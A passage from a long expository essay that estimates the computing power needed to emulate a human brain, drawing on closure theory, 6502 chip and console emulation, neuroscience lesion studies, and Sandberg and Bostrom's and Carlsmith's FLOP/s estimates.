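The mapping condition in its exact form suits systems that follow fixed rules, whereas brains are partly random. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, offer a test that allows for chance. Let X be the detailed process and Z the coarse one. Z has *informational closure* if, for any number L of future steps,

**I(past of Z; next L states of Z) = I(past of X; next L states of Z)**

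Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that someone who knows the whole detailed history can predict the coarse future no better than someone who knows only the coarse history.

One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one of the n molecules is picked at random and moves to the other chamber with probability q. If the left chamber holds z molecules, the number there falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. Neither probability depends on which molecules are where, so the count has informational closure. With 40 molecules, a model that tracks each molecule has about 10^12 possible states, while one that tracks only the count has 41. A still coarser description, which records only whether the left chamber holds more than half the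 molecules, lacks informational closure. Counts of 35 and 21 are both more than half, but a count of 21 is much more likely to drop below half soon.

Rosas and colleagues also define *causal closure*, which holds when adjusting finer detail gives no extra control over the coarse level's future. They prove that it is equivalent to informational closure, although it guarantees the results of interventions only if X includes everything relevant. A third property, *computational closure*, compares the smallest machines that predict each level as well as possible. Each machine treats all histories that lead to the same predictions as a single state. The coarse level has computational closure if merging states of the detailed machine gives the coarse machine. The coarse level then carries out a definite part of the system's whole computation. Informational closure guarantees computational closure,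 but a level with computational closure can still omit detail that would improve predictions of its future.

Closure can greatly reduce the computing needed for exact simulation. In one model of refugees moving between camps, the computing needed to simulate every person grows in proportion to the number of people, while the computing needed to simulate only how many people are at each place depends mainly on the number of places. But a level can pass the test for closure without being useful. Pure noise passes, for example, because no amount of detail helps to predict it.

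Data can also make a level look simpler than the mechanism beneath it. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) shows this with an invented neuron whose six inputs act in two groups of three. Firing becomes more likely only when all the inputs in a group are active at once. A model that treats each input's effect separately captures 55 per cent of the available information about firing at the level of single inputs. After two rounds of coarse-graining, the same kind of model captures 98.9 per cent of the available information, but there is less of it to capture. The coarse-graining has discarded most of the evidence that the inputs worked in groups. A simple model's success with brain recordings can therefore justify using it to predict those recordings, but cannot show that the neurons themselves work simply.

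### Noise, chaos and a single spike

Sandberg and Bostrom offer a reason to expect a cut-off in the brain somewhere above individual molecules. Heat constantly jostles the brain's molecules, so their exact positions vary uncontrollably from moment to moment. People can still recognise their friends and finish their sentences, so whatever produces these abilities must work for practically all of the molecular arrangements that this noise creates. If so, a model can replace the exact arrangement with averages and random numbers, provided that its errors stay within the range of the brain's own noise.

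The argument from noise applies only to detail that noise scrambles. Cells can depend on the exact sequence of a single DNA molecule because strong chemical bonds and repair mechanisms preserve it. Other molecular states that a neuron maintains could matter in the same way. The number of molecules of each kind may also matter, even if their positions don't.

Errors smaller than the noise are safe only if they are also random. Ten thousand independent random errors of size 1 largely cancel and typically add up to about 100, but ten thousand errors of size 0.1 in the same direction add up to 1,000. Making every synapse in a model slightly too strong could therefore do more damage than much larger random errors.

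A computer experiment seems to contradict the noise argument. In 2008 Eugene Izhikevich and the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman simulated a million neurons with almost half a billion synapses. When they altered a single spike, the firing of the whole network reorganised within half a second. Living brains can also be sensitive to single cells. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating one neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed. If a few molecules can determine whether a neuron fires, and one spike can change the activity of the whole network, molecular detail appears to matter.

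Fine detail does affect the exact sequence of spikes. If real brains are as sensitive as the simulated one, no feasible model will predict which neurons in a particular brain fire half a second from now. But random molecular events can also add or remove spikes in the living brain at any time, which would change its later firing too. The brain works anyway, so its abilities cannot depend on one exact sequence. The experiment therefore limits how closely a replica can match a particular brain's spikes, but it does not show that a replica must simulate molecules to have the brain's abilities.

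The air in an office is another example. Its temperature is easy to predict, even though each of its roughly 10^25 molecules follows a chaotic path that, according to *Prediction* (2010), becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an intermediate case, a chaotic system that can settle into either of two regions of its possible states. A coarse model can predict which region the system will circle in, but not its path within that region.

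For a brain, reproducing typical behaviour means getting the probabilities right. Suppose someone chooses tea on 70 per cent of mornings and coffee on the rest, and on some mornings the choice is so close that one spike could decide it. A good replica chooses tea about 70 per cent of the time, though not necessarily on the same mornings, and responds as the person would to a cold day or an empty tea tin. If a replica chooses tea half the time, it has an error that can't be attributed to chaos.

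### Whether brains have separate levels at all

The noise argument gives no reason to think that a model can leave out all detail below the level of neurons and spikes. Much of that idea's appeal comes from comparing the brain with a computer, a comparison that Chirimuuta (2022) criticises in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*. Marr introduced his three levels with a cash register and only later applied them to the brain. The levels also follow the order in which an engineer would decide what a device should do, choose a method and build it, but nobody designed the brain this way. Chirimuuta objects that finding neat levels in artefacts doesn't justify assuming that they exist in nature, so an argument that starts from the brain's likeness to a computer assumes what it should prove.

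Herbert Simon argued in the 1960s that evolution would produce separate levels even without a designer. A watchmaker who builds stable sub-assemblies and then joins them is more likely to finish a watch than one who has to assemble all the parts in one go. Simon reasoned that complex organisms could likewise evolve only through stable simpler units. These units would interact weakly, so scientists could study the whole without most of the detail inside each one.

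Against this, Chirimuuta cites the philosophers William Bechtel and Leonardo Bich, who argue that evolution works more like tinkering. It often gives an existing part a second function, which creates connections across levels that an engineer would keep apart. The parts that hold a computer together are distinct from those that process information, but in the brain this distinction is unclear. For example, researchers long assumed that glia, the brain's numerous non-spiking cells, only kept neurons supplied, but glia now appear to contribute to cognition too. The philosopher Rosa Cao, whom Carlsmith interviewed, has documented how closely chemical signalling in neurons resembles ordinary metabolism, and how many chemical sensors each neuron carries.

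Chirimuuta's 2026 paper adds an argument from efficiency. If a physical detail makes no difference to a system's function, the system isn't using it to carry information. Brains use a lot of energy for their size, so they could not have evolved to waste signalling capacity as digital chips do. The human brain runs on about 17 watts, so Chirimuuta expects it to exploit as many properties of its material as it can. A model that left those properties out would lack some of the brain's abilities, and one that included them might need too much computing power to run.

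Some of these objections can be answered. Lasers and rule 146 have self-contained higher levels without a designer, so tinkering does not rule them out. The noise argument does not involve a comparison with computers, and Chirimuuta accepts that noise limits how many physical properties a brain can use. If chemical signals matter, a model may still be able to represent them as concentrations. That would add many variables to each cell and increase the computing power needed, perhaps greatly, but it would not require simulating every molecule.

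A neuron's spike resembles the output of a digital gate because it has a fairly standard form. Chirimuuta reports the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin's view that brains do most of their signalling with local chemistry, which uses little energy, and reserve spikes, which use more, for fast, precise messages over long distances. If so, scale separation may be good between neurons but poor inside them, and a model could need far more detail within each cell than in the signals that cells exchange. Even good separation between neurons is uncertain, since Carlsmith notes evidence that a spike's effect at a synapse can depend on more than whether the spike occurred.

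Experts disagree about how much detail can be left out partly because they put the burden of proof in different places. Carlsmith found that some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that a given simplification is safe. Nobody can yet test a simplification directly, even for one neuron. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that nobody can reliably measure how a neuron's output depends on the pattern of inputs across its synapses.

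The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate it, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what its nervous system does. The map alone is evidently not enough. But because it omits the strengths of the connections, the failure does not show whether a good model would need chemistry or only better measurements of the synapses.

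## One computer chip counted from transistors to programs

Engineers know how a computer chip's parts connect and what each part does, so they can count its operations at several levels of abstraction, simulate it at each level, and check whether the simulation still runs the chip's programs. Nobody can yet do this for a worm or a human brain. The MOS 6502, a processor from 1975, is small enough for this test and unusually well documented. It or a nearly identical chip ran the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers and the Atari VCS games console.

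According to *Java Based Transistor Level CPU Simulation Speedup Techniques* (Wojtowicz, 2015), the 6502 chip has about 3,500 transistors, which form roughly 1,400 logic gates. The clock signal that keeps its parts in step originally ran at 1 to 2 megahertz (MHz), or 1 to 2 million cycles per second. An instruction takes two to seven cycles, so at 1 MHz the chip carries out about 300,000 instructions per second. The table applies the formula for computing power to the chip at that speed.

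| Description of the 6502 | Parts | Updates per part per second | Operations per update | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1 | 300,000 | 1 | 3 × 10^5 |
| Logic gates | 1,400 | 10^6 | 1 | 1.4 × 10^9 |
| Transistors as on-off switches | 3,500 | 10^6 | 1 | 3.5 × 10^9 |
| Transistors with continuous voltages | 3,500 | 10^9 | 100 | 3.5 × 10^14 |

Simulating the transistors as switches takes about 10,000 times as many operations as the number of instructions the chip executes in the same second of the same program. The bottom row is a rough illustration, which assumes that a simulator follows the voltages in steps of a billionth of a second and needs 100 arithmetic operations to calculate each transistor's current. On those assumptions, simulating a 1975 home-computer chip would take more computing power than many supercomputers of the early 2000s had.

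The count for switches is too high in one respect, because most transistors do not change in a given clock cycle. Wojtowicz describes a simulator that takes advantage of this:

1. When the clock signal changes, the program lists the wires that the change affects.
2. For each listed wire, it collects the group of wires that switched-on transistors currently join to it.
3. If the group includes the ground connection, all its wires become 0. If not, but it includes the power supply or a component that holds a wire high by default, they all become 1.
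4. Where a changed wire controls a transistor, that transistor turns on or off, and the program lists the wires this may affect for the next round.
5. The rounds continue until the list is empty, which usually takes 10 to 18 rounds.

The program evaluates only a few hundred groups of wires per clock cycle, roughly a tenth of the number of transistors. Most groups contain one to three wires. This reduces the computation without changing the level of description, as event-driven programs do for synapses.

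The gap is wider in chips made for AI. Nvidia's V100 chip, introduced in 2017, has 21 billion transistors and a clock rate of about 1.5 billion cycles per second. Multiplying the two gives 3.2 × 10^19 transistor updates per second, although most of the transistors stay unchanged in any given cycle. Carlsmith puts the chip's computing power at about 10^14 FLOP/s, about 300,000 times less. That rating is for 16-bit numbers, which the chip multiplies in special circuits. For more precise 32-bit numbers, its rated speed is about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and the factor rises to 2 million. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip's purpose and counted one operation per transistor per cycle would overestimate its arithmetic speed by these factors.

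### What one multiplication takes

Much of the gap arises because a single arithmetic operation needs many transistors. According to figures Carlsmith collected, a digital circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about 3,000 transistors, and one for 32-bit numbers takes over 20,000. Such a circuit works rather like long multiplication on paper. It multiplies each digit of one number by every digit of the other and adds up the results, which means 64 single-digit products for 8-bit numbers and 1,024 for 32-bit numbers.

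These circuits account for only part of the V100. At 10^14 FLOP/s, the chip completes about 67,000 operations per clock cycle, so it has more than 300,000 transistors for each operation. A 32-bit multiplier would use about 7 per cent of those 300,000. The rest store numbers, move them, control which operation runs next, or belong to circuits for other kinds of arithmetic that are idle at the time.

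The 6502 has no multiplication circuit, so its programs multiply by shifting and adding. This takes a few dozen instructions and more than a hundred clock cycles for two 8-bit numbers. The same calculation therefore counts as one multiplication, a few dozen instructions or more than 350,000 transistor updates.

Counting transistors can also give an answer that is too low. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, whom Carlsmith cites, estimated that an analogue circuit can multiply two electric currents to 8-bit precision with four to eight transistors. The circuit uses the continuous relation between voltage and current in each transistor, whereas a digital circuit uses transistors as switches. Someone who treated the analogue transistors as switches would count at most eight operations, but a digital replica would need 3,000 switches to do the same multiplication. To estimate computing power from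 a count of parts, the modeller therefore has to know which properties of the parts the system uses.

### How fast the simulators run

In 2010 a group of enthusiasts called Visual6502 released a simulator of the chip. To build it, they removed the casing with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced every transistor and wire. The simulator treats each transistor as a switch and each wire as high, low or floating (nothing currently sets its voltage). The table shows the speeds of this and later simulators, taken from Wojtowicz and from NESdev Wiki's *6502*, a history of efforts to simulate the chip in real time.

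| Simulator | Simulated clock cycles per second | Slowdown from 1 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| Switches, in a web browser with animation (2010) | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Switches, in a browser without animation (2011) | 250 | 4,000 |
| Switches, rewritten in the language C (2010) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Switches, Wojtowicz's improved Java program (2015) | 3,200–3,500 | about 300 |
| Mostly gates, in software | 4,000 | 250 |
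| Mostly gates, on a reconfigurable chip | 1,000,000 | none |

The fastest switch simulator ran over 3,000 times as fast as the slowest, though both described the chip at the same level. The speedup came from better browsers, better code and removing the animation. Wojtowicz's changes, such as reusing lists instead of creating new ones for every group, made one program three to four times as fast. A measured slowdown therefore depends on the quality of the program as well as the level of description.

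Modeling gates instead of transistors sped up the software surprisingly little. One reason may be that some of the 6502's circuits do not reduce neatly to gates, so the model still keeps approximate voltages for them. The same model ran 250 times as fast on a reconfigurable chip, whose gates a user can connect in any pattern, because all parts of the model update at once there, while an ordinary processor has to update most of them in turn.

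Moving up to instructions saves much more computation. Wojtowicz notes that emulators at this level often run programs much faster than the original machine. His computer had a 2.6 gigahertz processor, so his switch simulator used about 750,000 of its clock cycles for each cycle of the 6502. An emulator that kept pace with a 1 MHz chip could use no more than 2,600. The instruction-level emulator therefore needs at most about 1/290 as many clock cycles, and usually fewer.

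Emulators can also replace whole functions of a system. UltraHLE, a 1999 emulator of the Nintendo 64 console, detected a game's requests for graphics and had the PC's graphics card draw the result, without simulating each step of the console's graphics chip. This made some games playable on home computers of the time, but many others did not work.

Some machines have no higher level to simulate. The arcade game *Pong* had no processor and no program, only logic components wired together to move a ball and two bats. An emulator called DICE therefore simulates the components, and Wojtowicz reports that it needs a 3 gigahertz PC to run simple games of this kind at close to their original speed. *Pong* is a far simpler game than *Donkey Kong*, but it takes a lot of computing power to emulate faithfully because it has no instruction level.

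### Games that break on a faster emulator

For years, most people who emulated the Super Nintendo (SNES), a console from 1990, used ZSNES, which was fast but inaccurate. Many games ran almost perfectly on it, according to mGBA's *emulation accuracy* (2017), a post by the developer of another emulator, and many players considered that good enough. Another SNES emulator, bsnes, later renamed higan, reproduced the timing of the console's components cycle by cycle and became known for being accurate but slow. Its programmer wrote, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *A Quest For the Perfect SNES Emulator*, that emulators in the 1990s had managed with a 25 MHz processor, while an accurate one may need up to 3 GHz. That is 120 times the clock rate, and a modern processor also does more in each cycle.

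Some of the errors in the faster emulator are easy to miss. In the opening of a *Legend of Zelda* game, three spinning triangles finish turning too early on ZSNES, because it runs the console's processor over 40 per cent too fast. Others affect play. In *Air Strike Patrol*, a shadow under the aircraft helps the player aim bombs. The game creates the shadow by changing the video settings while the console is partway through drawing a line of the picture. An emulator that draws each line in a single time step cannot show the shadow, however accurately it emulates each instruction.

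The 6502 has similar exceptions at a lower level. Each instruction has a number, but the chip also responds to some numbers that its designers didn't assign to any instruction. The reconfigurable-chip model passed a test of every official instruction but failed on 16 unofficial ones. NESdev Wiki attributes the failures to essentially analogue behaviour, which depends on voltages that the digital model leaves out. Designers normally build digital circuits so that such detail doesn't affect the result, but only for the inputs they have in mind. Even so, a contributor to the forum thread *Transistor level emulation* doubts that simulating the voltages of the whole chip would be useful, and suggests doing so only for the parts where analogue behaviour matters.

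Testing alone cannot prove that an emulator has no such gaps. On near.sh, the programmer of bsnes explains that by "100% compatibility" he meant that several people had tested every commercially released SNES game and he had fixed every bug they found. The testers might never have triggered some event in a game, and some faults might affect only software that nobody has written. In a piece quoted by OSNews, he described the exact timing of the video processors as the one major challenge still remaining in 2020, after 15 years of work.

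### The same answers with less arithmetic

Like the number of transistor updates, the number of instructions a program executes is not the minimum needed to produce its result. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time does 999 additions. The formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same total, 500,500, with one addition, one multiplication and one division. For the numbers from 1 to a million, the program does 999,999 additions, while the formula still needs three operations. An emulator that reproduces every instruction of the program also repeats its unnecessary additions.

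Memory can replace arithmetic too. Programmers of the 6502 sometimes avoided the slow shift-and-add method of multiplying by using the identity

**ab = (a + b)²/4 − (a − b)²/4**

The program stores n²/4, rounded down, for every n from 0 to 510, which takes about 1,000 bytes. To multiply 7 by 5, it looks up the entries for their sum, 12, and their difference, 2. It subtracts the second entry, 1, from the first, 36, to get 35. A table of all 65,536 products of two 8-bit numbers would make the subtraction unnecessary, but at two bytes per product it would take 131,072 bytes, twice what the 6502 can address directly. A full table for 32-bit numbers would take about 150 million terabytes.

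In principle, a lookup table could replace an entire game. If a console reads a joystick with five switches 60 times a second, each reading has up to 32 possible values, and ten seconds of play allow about 10^903 different histories. Looking up the right picture for each history would take almost no arithmetic, but the table would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Carlsmith excludes such cases by assuming that memory is plentiful but not unrealistically so. Without some such limit, the outputs of almost any system could be reproduced with close to zero computing power.

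A much smaller table is enough if the test is narrow. With nobody at the controls, a game generally shows the same pictures every time it starts, so a video recording can reproduce them without any of the game's logic until someone moves the joystick. A program that only adds can replace a 6502 running a calculator program and needs little computing power, but it cannot run *Pitfall*. An estimate based on one task leaves out the computing power that other tasks would require.

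### Neuroscience methods applied to the 6502

Someone modelling the 6502 already knows that it has a level of instructions. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording studied the Visual6502 reconstruction as if it were a brain, to find out whether someone without the manual would discover that level. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), Brown had already imagined a similar study, in which a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and concludes that the video card is necessary for video.

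Jonas and Kording used three Atari games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. Their simulator ran 1,000 clock cycles per second, so ten seconds of a game took about three hours. This was too slow for anyone to play, and the games started up by themselves. The researchers lesioned each of 3,510 transistors by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

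| Effect of the lesion | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
| One game fails | 186 | 5% |
| Two games fail | 200 | 6% |
| All three games fail | 1,560 | 44% |

The transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that many programs use. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from the lesions that some transistors are specialised for *Donkey Kong*. Whether a transistor seems necessary can depend on the game tested, as it did for 386 of them.

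It would also be unsafe to leave the 1,565 apparently unnecessary transistors out of a model. The test covered only three programs and ended at the first picture. The 6502 has circuits for decimal arithmetic, for example, which a game may not use until it has to update a score. Removing a transistor could also cause a failure when it needs to switch on, even if it is harmless when stuck on.

The other methods produced data that looked much like recordings from brains. Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike. They found a few transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, but none of the five they examined was directly involved in setting that brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms, as it does in brain tissue, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for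 detecting influence between regions found some real connections and missed others. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and picked out the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

None of this revealed that a processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to a unit that does arithmetic, as engineering students learn. The researchers had complete data and could manipulate any part of the chip, so more data of the same kind would not have helped.

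Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from chips in many ways and that better experiments might have worked. For example, lesions would have been easier to interpret if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation instead of running a game, which uses many functions at once. They also point out that the chip should have been easier to study than a brain, since it has one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron and several sources of randomness.

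Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) investigated another weakness of the lesion method in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, using a small network they had evolved to play *Space Invaders*. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves. Disabling one neuron and all 11 of its connections made little difference to the score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. The researchers then disabled many combinations of neurons and averaged the difference each neuron made across them. By this measure, the neuron that had seemed unimportant contributed the most. Lesioning parts one at a time is therefore an unreliable way to decide what can be left out of a model to reduce the computing power it needs.

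In the 6502 experiment, the researchers could run the games without understanding the chip, because a wiring map and a rule for one kind of transistor were enough. But simulating every switch took far more computation than a model of the chip's instructions would have needed. Similarly, someone who knows a brain's wiring and how each type of neuron behaves might be able to run it without knowing what its circuits do, but might use far more computing power than necessary. Failing to find a simpler level in the brain with present methods would be weak evidence that none exists, since the same methods missed the one in the 6502. But *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a Stanford commentary on the experiment, points out that the brain may have no comparable hierarchy of modules.

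## The brain counted from neural populations to molecules

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the processing needed to simulate a human brain in real time at different levels of description, as in the 6502 estimate. The table gives their figures for eight levels. They also listed two coarser levels, functional modules and the connections between brain regions, but did not estimate the processing these would need.

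| Level | Parts | Updates per second | FLOPs per update | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural populations | 10^13 connections | 10^2 | 1 | 10^15 | 50 |
| Spiking network | 10^15 connections | 10^3 | 10 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^4 | 10^3 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Metabolites | 10^18 concentrations | 10^4 | 10^3 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| Proteins | 10^19 concentrations | 10^4 | 10^3 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
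| States of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10^4 | 10^3 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10^21 states | 10^6 | 10^3 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^3 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

The top row represents each *population* of about a thousand neurons only by its average activity. A spiking network includes the spikes of every neuron. The electrophysiological level divides each neuron into *compartments*, small sections that each have their own voltage and ion concentrations. The next level adds about 100 metabolites, the small molecules that a cell's chemistry makes and uses up, in each of 10^16 compartments. The remaining rows add proteins, then the states and locations of protein complexes, and finally every individual molecule.

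The formula for computing power reproduces the top row, since 10^13 connections × 100 updates per second × 1 operation comes to 10^15 FLOP/s. For single molecules it gives 10^25 × 10^15 × 10^3, or 10^43 FLOP/s. Of the 28 orders of magnitude between them, 12 come from the number of parts, 13 from the shorter time step and only 3 from the work in each update. Molecules take so much computing power to simulate largely because they move so fast that a model has to advance in steps of a millionth of a billionth of a second, compared with a hundredth of a second for neural populations. Memory grows by only about 13 orders of magnitude, because a shorter time step doesn't add values to store.

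The entries for the spiking network multiply to 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times the figure that Sandberg and Bostrom printed, as Carlsmith points out in an endnote. The electrophysiology row is similarly ambiguous. Its original entry is a thousand operations *per millisecond* for each compartment, which would make 10^21 FLOP/s. The printed total is ten times higher, which corresponds to a thousand operations for each of the ten time steps in a millisecond. Sandberg and Bostrom describe their counts as debatable and accurate only to an order of magnitude, and a tenfold error is small compared with the gap between most of the rows.

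For other animals, they suggest scaling the figures by the number of synapses. A mouse has about 0.1 per cent as many as a human, so an electrophysiological model of its brain would need about 10^19 FLOP/s, the same as the corrected figure for a spiking network model of a human brain. Modelling a brain at the electrophysiological level instead of as a spiking network therefore raises the estimate about 1,000 times, as much as going from a mouse brain to a human one.

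### The workshop poll

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where participants answered an informal poll about how much detail an emulation would need. Most answers fell between a spiking network and the metabolite level, which correspond to 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought an emulation might have to include the states or locations of protein complexes, at least until researchers learned what they could leave out. Some thought anything coarser than electrophysiology would lose the properties of an individual brain.

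The poll is weak evidence because people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are more likely than other scientists to think it feasible. Emulation is feasible only if a fairly coarse level is enough. The thirteen participants Sandberg and Bostrom thank include philosophers, an economist and nanotechnology researchers as well as people who work on brains. At least two of them, Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, had already published their own estimates of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith warns of strong selection effects in the poll and similar ones in his own interviews with more than 30 experts, which he thinks probably favoured lower figures.

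Some evidence supports the optimists. Carlsmith cites research in which the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons varied along only about ten dimensions, so about ten numbers were enough to describe it. If the rest is redundancy that protects against noise, a model could replace large groups of neurons with a few variables. However, animals in experiments usually perform very simple tasks, and their brains may use more dimensions for harder ones. A short description of recorded activity is also a model only if the current values of those numbers are enough to predict the next ones, as the mapping condition requires.

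### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith chose his level by asking how one cell can affect another. A process inside a cell matters to behaviour only if it changes the signals that the cell sends, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out everything else in the cell. He made separate budgets for the effects of spikes at synapses, for each neuron's decision to fire, for learning, and for all other kinds of signal. The budget for synapses is

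**10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s**

Neurons spike less often than many people assume, because spikes use a lot of energy. Carlsmith relies on Peter Lennie's 2003 estimate that neurons in the human cortex average 0.16 spikes per second. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would take more than the whole body. Recordings may give higher rates because they tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that experimenters could overlook them.

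The lower figure of one FLOP per spike assumes that a spike simply adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for this addition, compared with 32 bits for a standard floating-point number. He bases this on a study that found a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits of information, and on other estimates that are lower.

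The upper figure of 100 FLOPs allows for effects that a single addition leaves out. A spike opens channels in the receiving membrane that take time to close, so its effect can overlap with that of the next spike. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations for this. Synapses are also unreliable. The chance that a spike releases any chemical at a given release site ranges from below 10 per cent to above 90 per cent. A program can imitate this with random numbers, which takes little computation, but the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that the brain might control the randomness in more complicated ways.

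Learning has a budget of its own, because the weights change. Researchers disagree about how the brain changes them, so Carlsmith compared the costs of several candidate methods:

- *Hebbian rules* strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the neurons on either side of it. They take perhaps 3 to 5 operations per update.
- *Gradient descent*, the usual way to train artificial networks, calculates how each weight contributed to an error. This roughly doubles the cost of running the network, because the calculation passes back through every connection.
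- A model that Benna and Fusi published in 2016 gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories do not overwrite old ones. Carlsmith's very uncertain estimate is that it costs 2 to 30 times as much as a model with one number per synapse.

Methods that also use the curvature of the error are more powerful, but they would need far more computation in a network as large as the brain. One of Carlsmith's advisers thought it very implausible that the brain uses them, and another had seen no proposal for how neurons could implement them.

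Some learning involves growing new connections, but this is too rare to add much computation. In adult mice, 3 to 5 per cent of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, are replaced over two weeks. If a human brain had 10^15 synapses and replaced 5 per cent of them every two weeks, it would replace about 40 million per second. Its synapses would together receive at least 10^14 spikes per second, so a model could use a million operations on each new synapse without exceeding the lowest estimate of the operations needed for those spikes.

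Carlsmith concluded that 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike should also cover learning, or fewer if learning is mostly slow. His estimate for firing decisions happens to span the same range as his estimate for synapses, and he gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He concedes that his limits are neither principled nor independent of one another. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording, one of the researchers who lesioned the 6502, suggested to him that the brain may also learn by adjusting ion channels. There are many more ion channels than synapses, so learning would take more computation if Kording is right.

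### Spikes or time steps

Carlsmith's estimate uses the event-driven approach and includes no computation for a synapse between spikes. The table shows how much more computation is needed to update every synapse at every time step, if each update takes one FLOP.

| What the modeller charges for | Updates per synapse per second | FLOP/s for 10^14 synapses | FLOP/s for 10^15 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
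| Each spike, at a low rate | 0.1 | 10^13 | 10^14 |
| Each spike, at a higher rate | 1 | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Each step of 1 ms | 1,000 | 10^17 | 10^18 |
| Each step of 0.1 ms | 10,000 | 10^18 | 10^19 |

If every synapse is updated each millisecond instead of only when a spike arrives, the estimate rises to 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s at one FLOP per update, although the neurons, synapses and spikes are the same. At 100 FLOPs per update, it would be 10^19 to 10^20. Much of the disagreement between Carlsmith's estimate and Sandberg and Bostrom's comes from this choice of when to update. If Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network updated each connection once per second, when a spike arrived, instead of a thousand times, their corrected estimate would fall from 10^19 to 10^16 FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range.

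A program can skip the quiet periods between spikes if the synapse's weight stays constant, because there is nothing to calculate. If some quantity fades at a fixed rate, the program can wait until the next spike and calculate the whole change at once. But if the synapse's chemistry reacts continuously to the receiving neuron's voltage, or to chemicals from neighbouring cells, its state at the next spike depends on how these varied in between, and the program may have to follow it step by step.

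Neurons need to be treated separately from synapses because a neuron may receive thousands of spikes for each one it sends. A 2009 simulation of a cortex updated neurons every millisecond but synapses only when spikes arrived. For a human brain, this method limits the computationally demanding regular updates to 10^11 neurons, rather than 10^14 or more synapses.

### Slower signals

A model of spikes and weights leaves out some signals, including *neuropeptides*, relatively large molecules that neurons release into the fluid between cells. These certainly affect behaviour, but Carlsmith expects them to add little to the computing power needed, because they are slow, rare and imprecise. A neuropeptide may travel hundreds of micrometres, while an ordinary signal crosses a gap of about 20 nanometres. Releasing one packet of neuropeptide may take some 400 spikes, and cells that produce the hormone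 oxytocin release about one packet every few seconds.

If every neuron in the brain released one packet every three seconds, there would be about 3 × 10^10 releases per second, compared with 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses. A model could use 300 FLOPs for each release before the total reached the lowest compute estimate for synapses.

Glia are harder to dismiss. In zebrafish, glial cells called *astrocytes* track whether the animal's actions are failing and eventually make it change its behaviour. Some astrocytes respond to nearby neurons in about a tenth of a second, though many other astrocyte signals take seconds or longer. Carlsmith expects glia to add little to the computing power needed, because the brain has only about one glial cell per neuron and a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. If modelling a glial cell took as much computing power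 as modelling a neuron, glia would at most double the estimate. However, by one estimate a human astrocyte influences about two million synapses. If it treats each of them differently, counting cells would greatly understate the computing power needed.

Other signals may also need to be modelled. Electrical synapses, which let current flow directly from one cell to another, are rarer than chemical ones but may need an update at every time step. With steps of 1 ms and one spike per second at each chemical synapse, electrical synapses would require more computation than chemical ones unless they were at least a thousand times rarer. The electric fields around active neurons also affect neighbouring neurons, but they shift the voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, and a resting neuron needs a change of about 15 millivolts to fire. Changes in blood flow affect whole clusters of cells at once,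 so even if they carry information, a model could probably represent them with few variables.

A model that includes chemistry can need far less computing power than Sandberg and Bostrom's metabolite row, depending on how finely it divides space and time. That row reaches 10^25 FLOP/s by updating 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments 10,000 times per second. Updating them once per second would reduce this to 10^21. Also keeping one concentration of each chemical per neuron, instead of one per compartment, would reduce it to 10^16, nine orders of magnitude below the original estimate.

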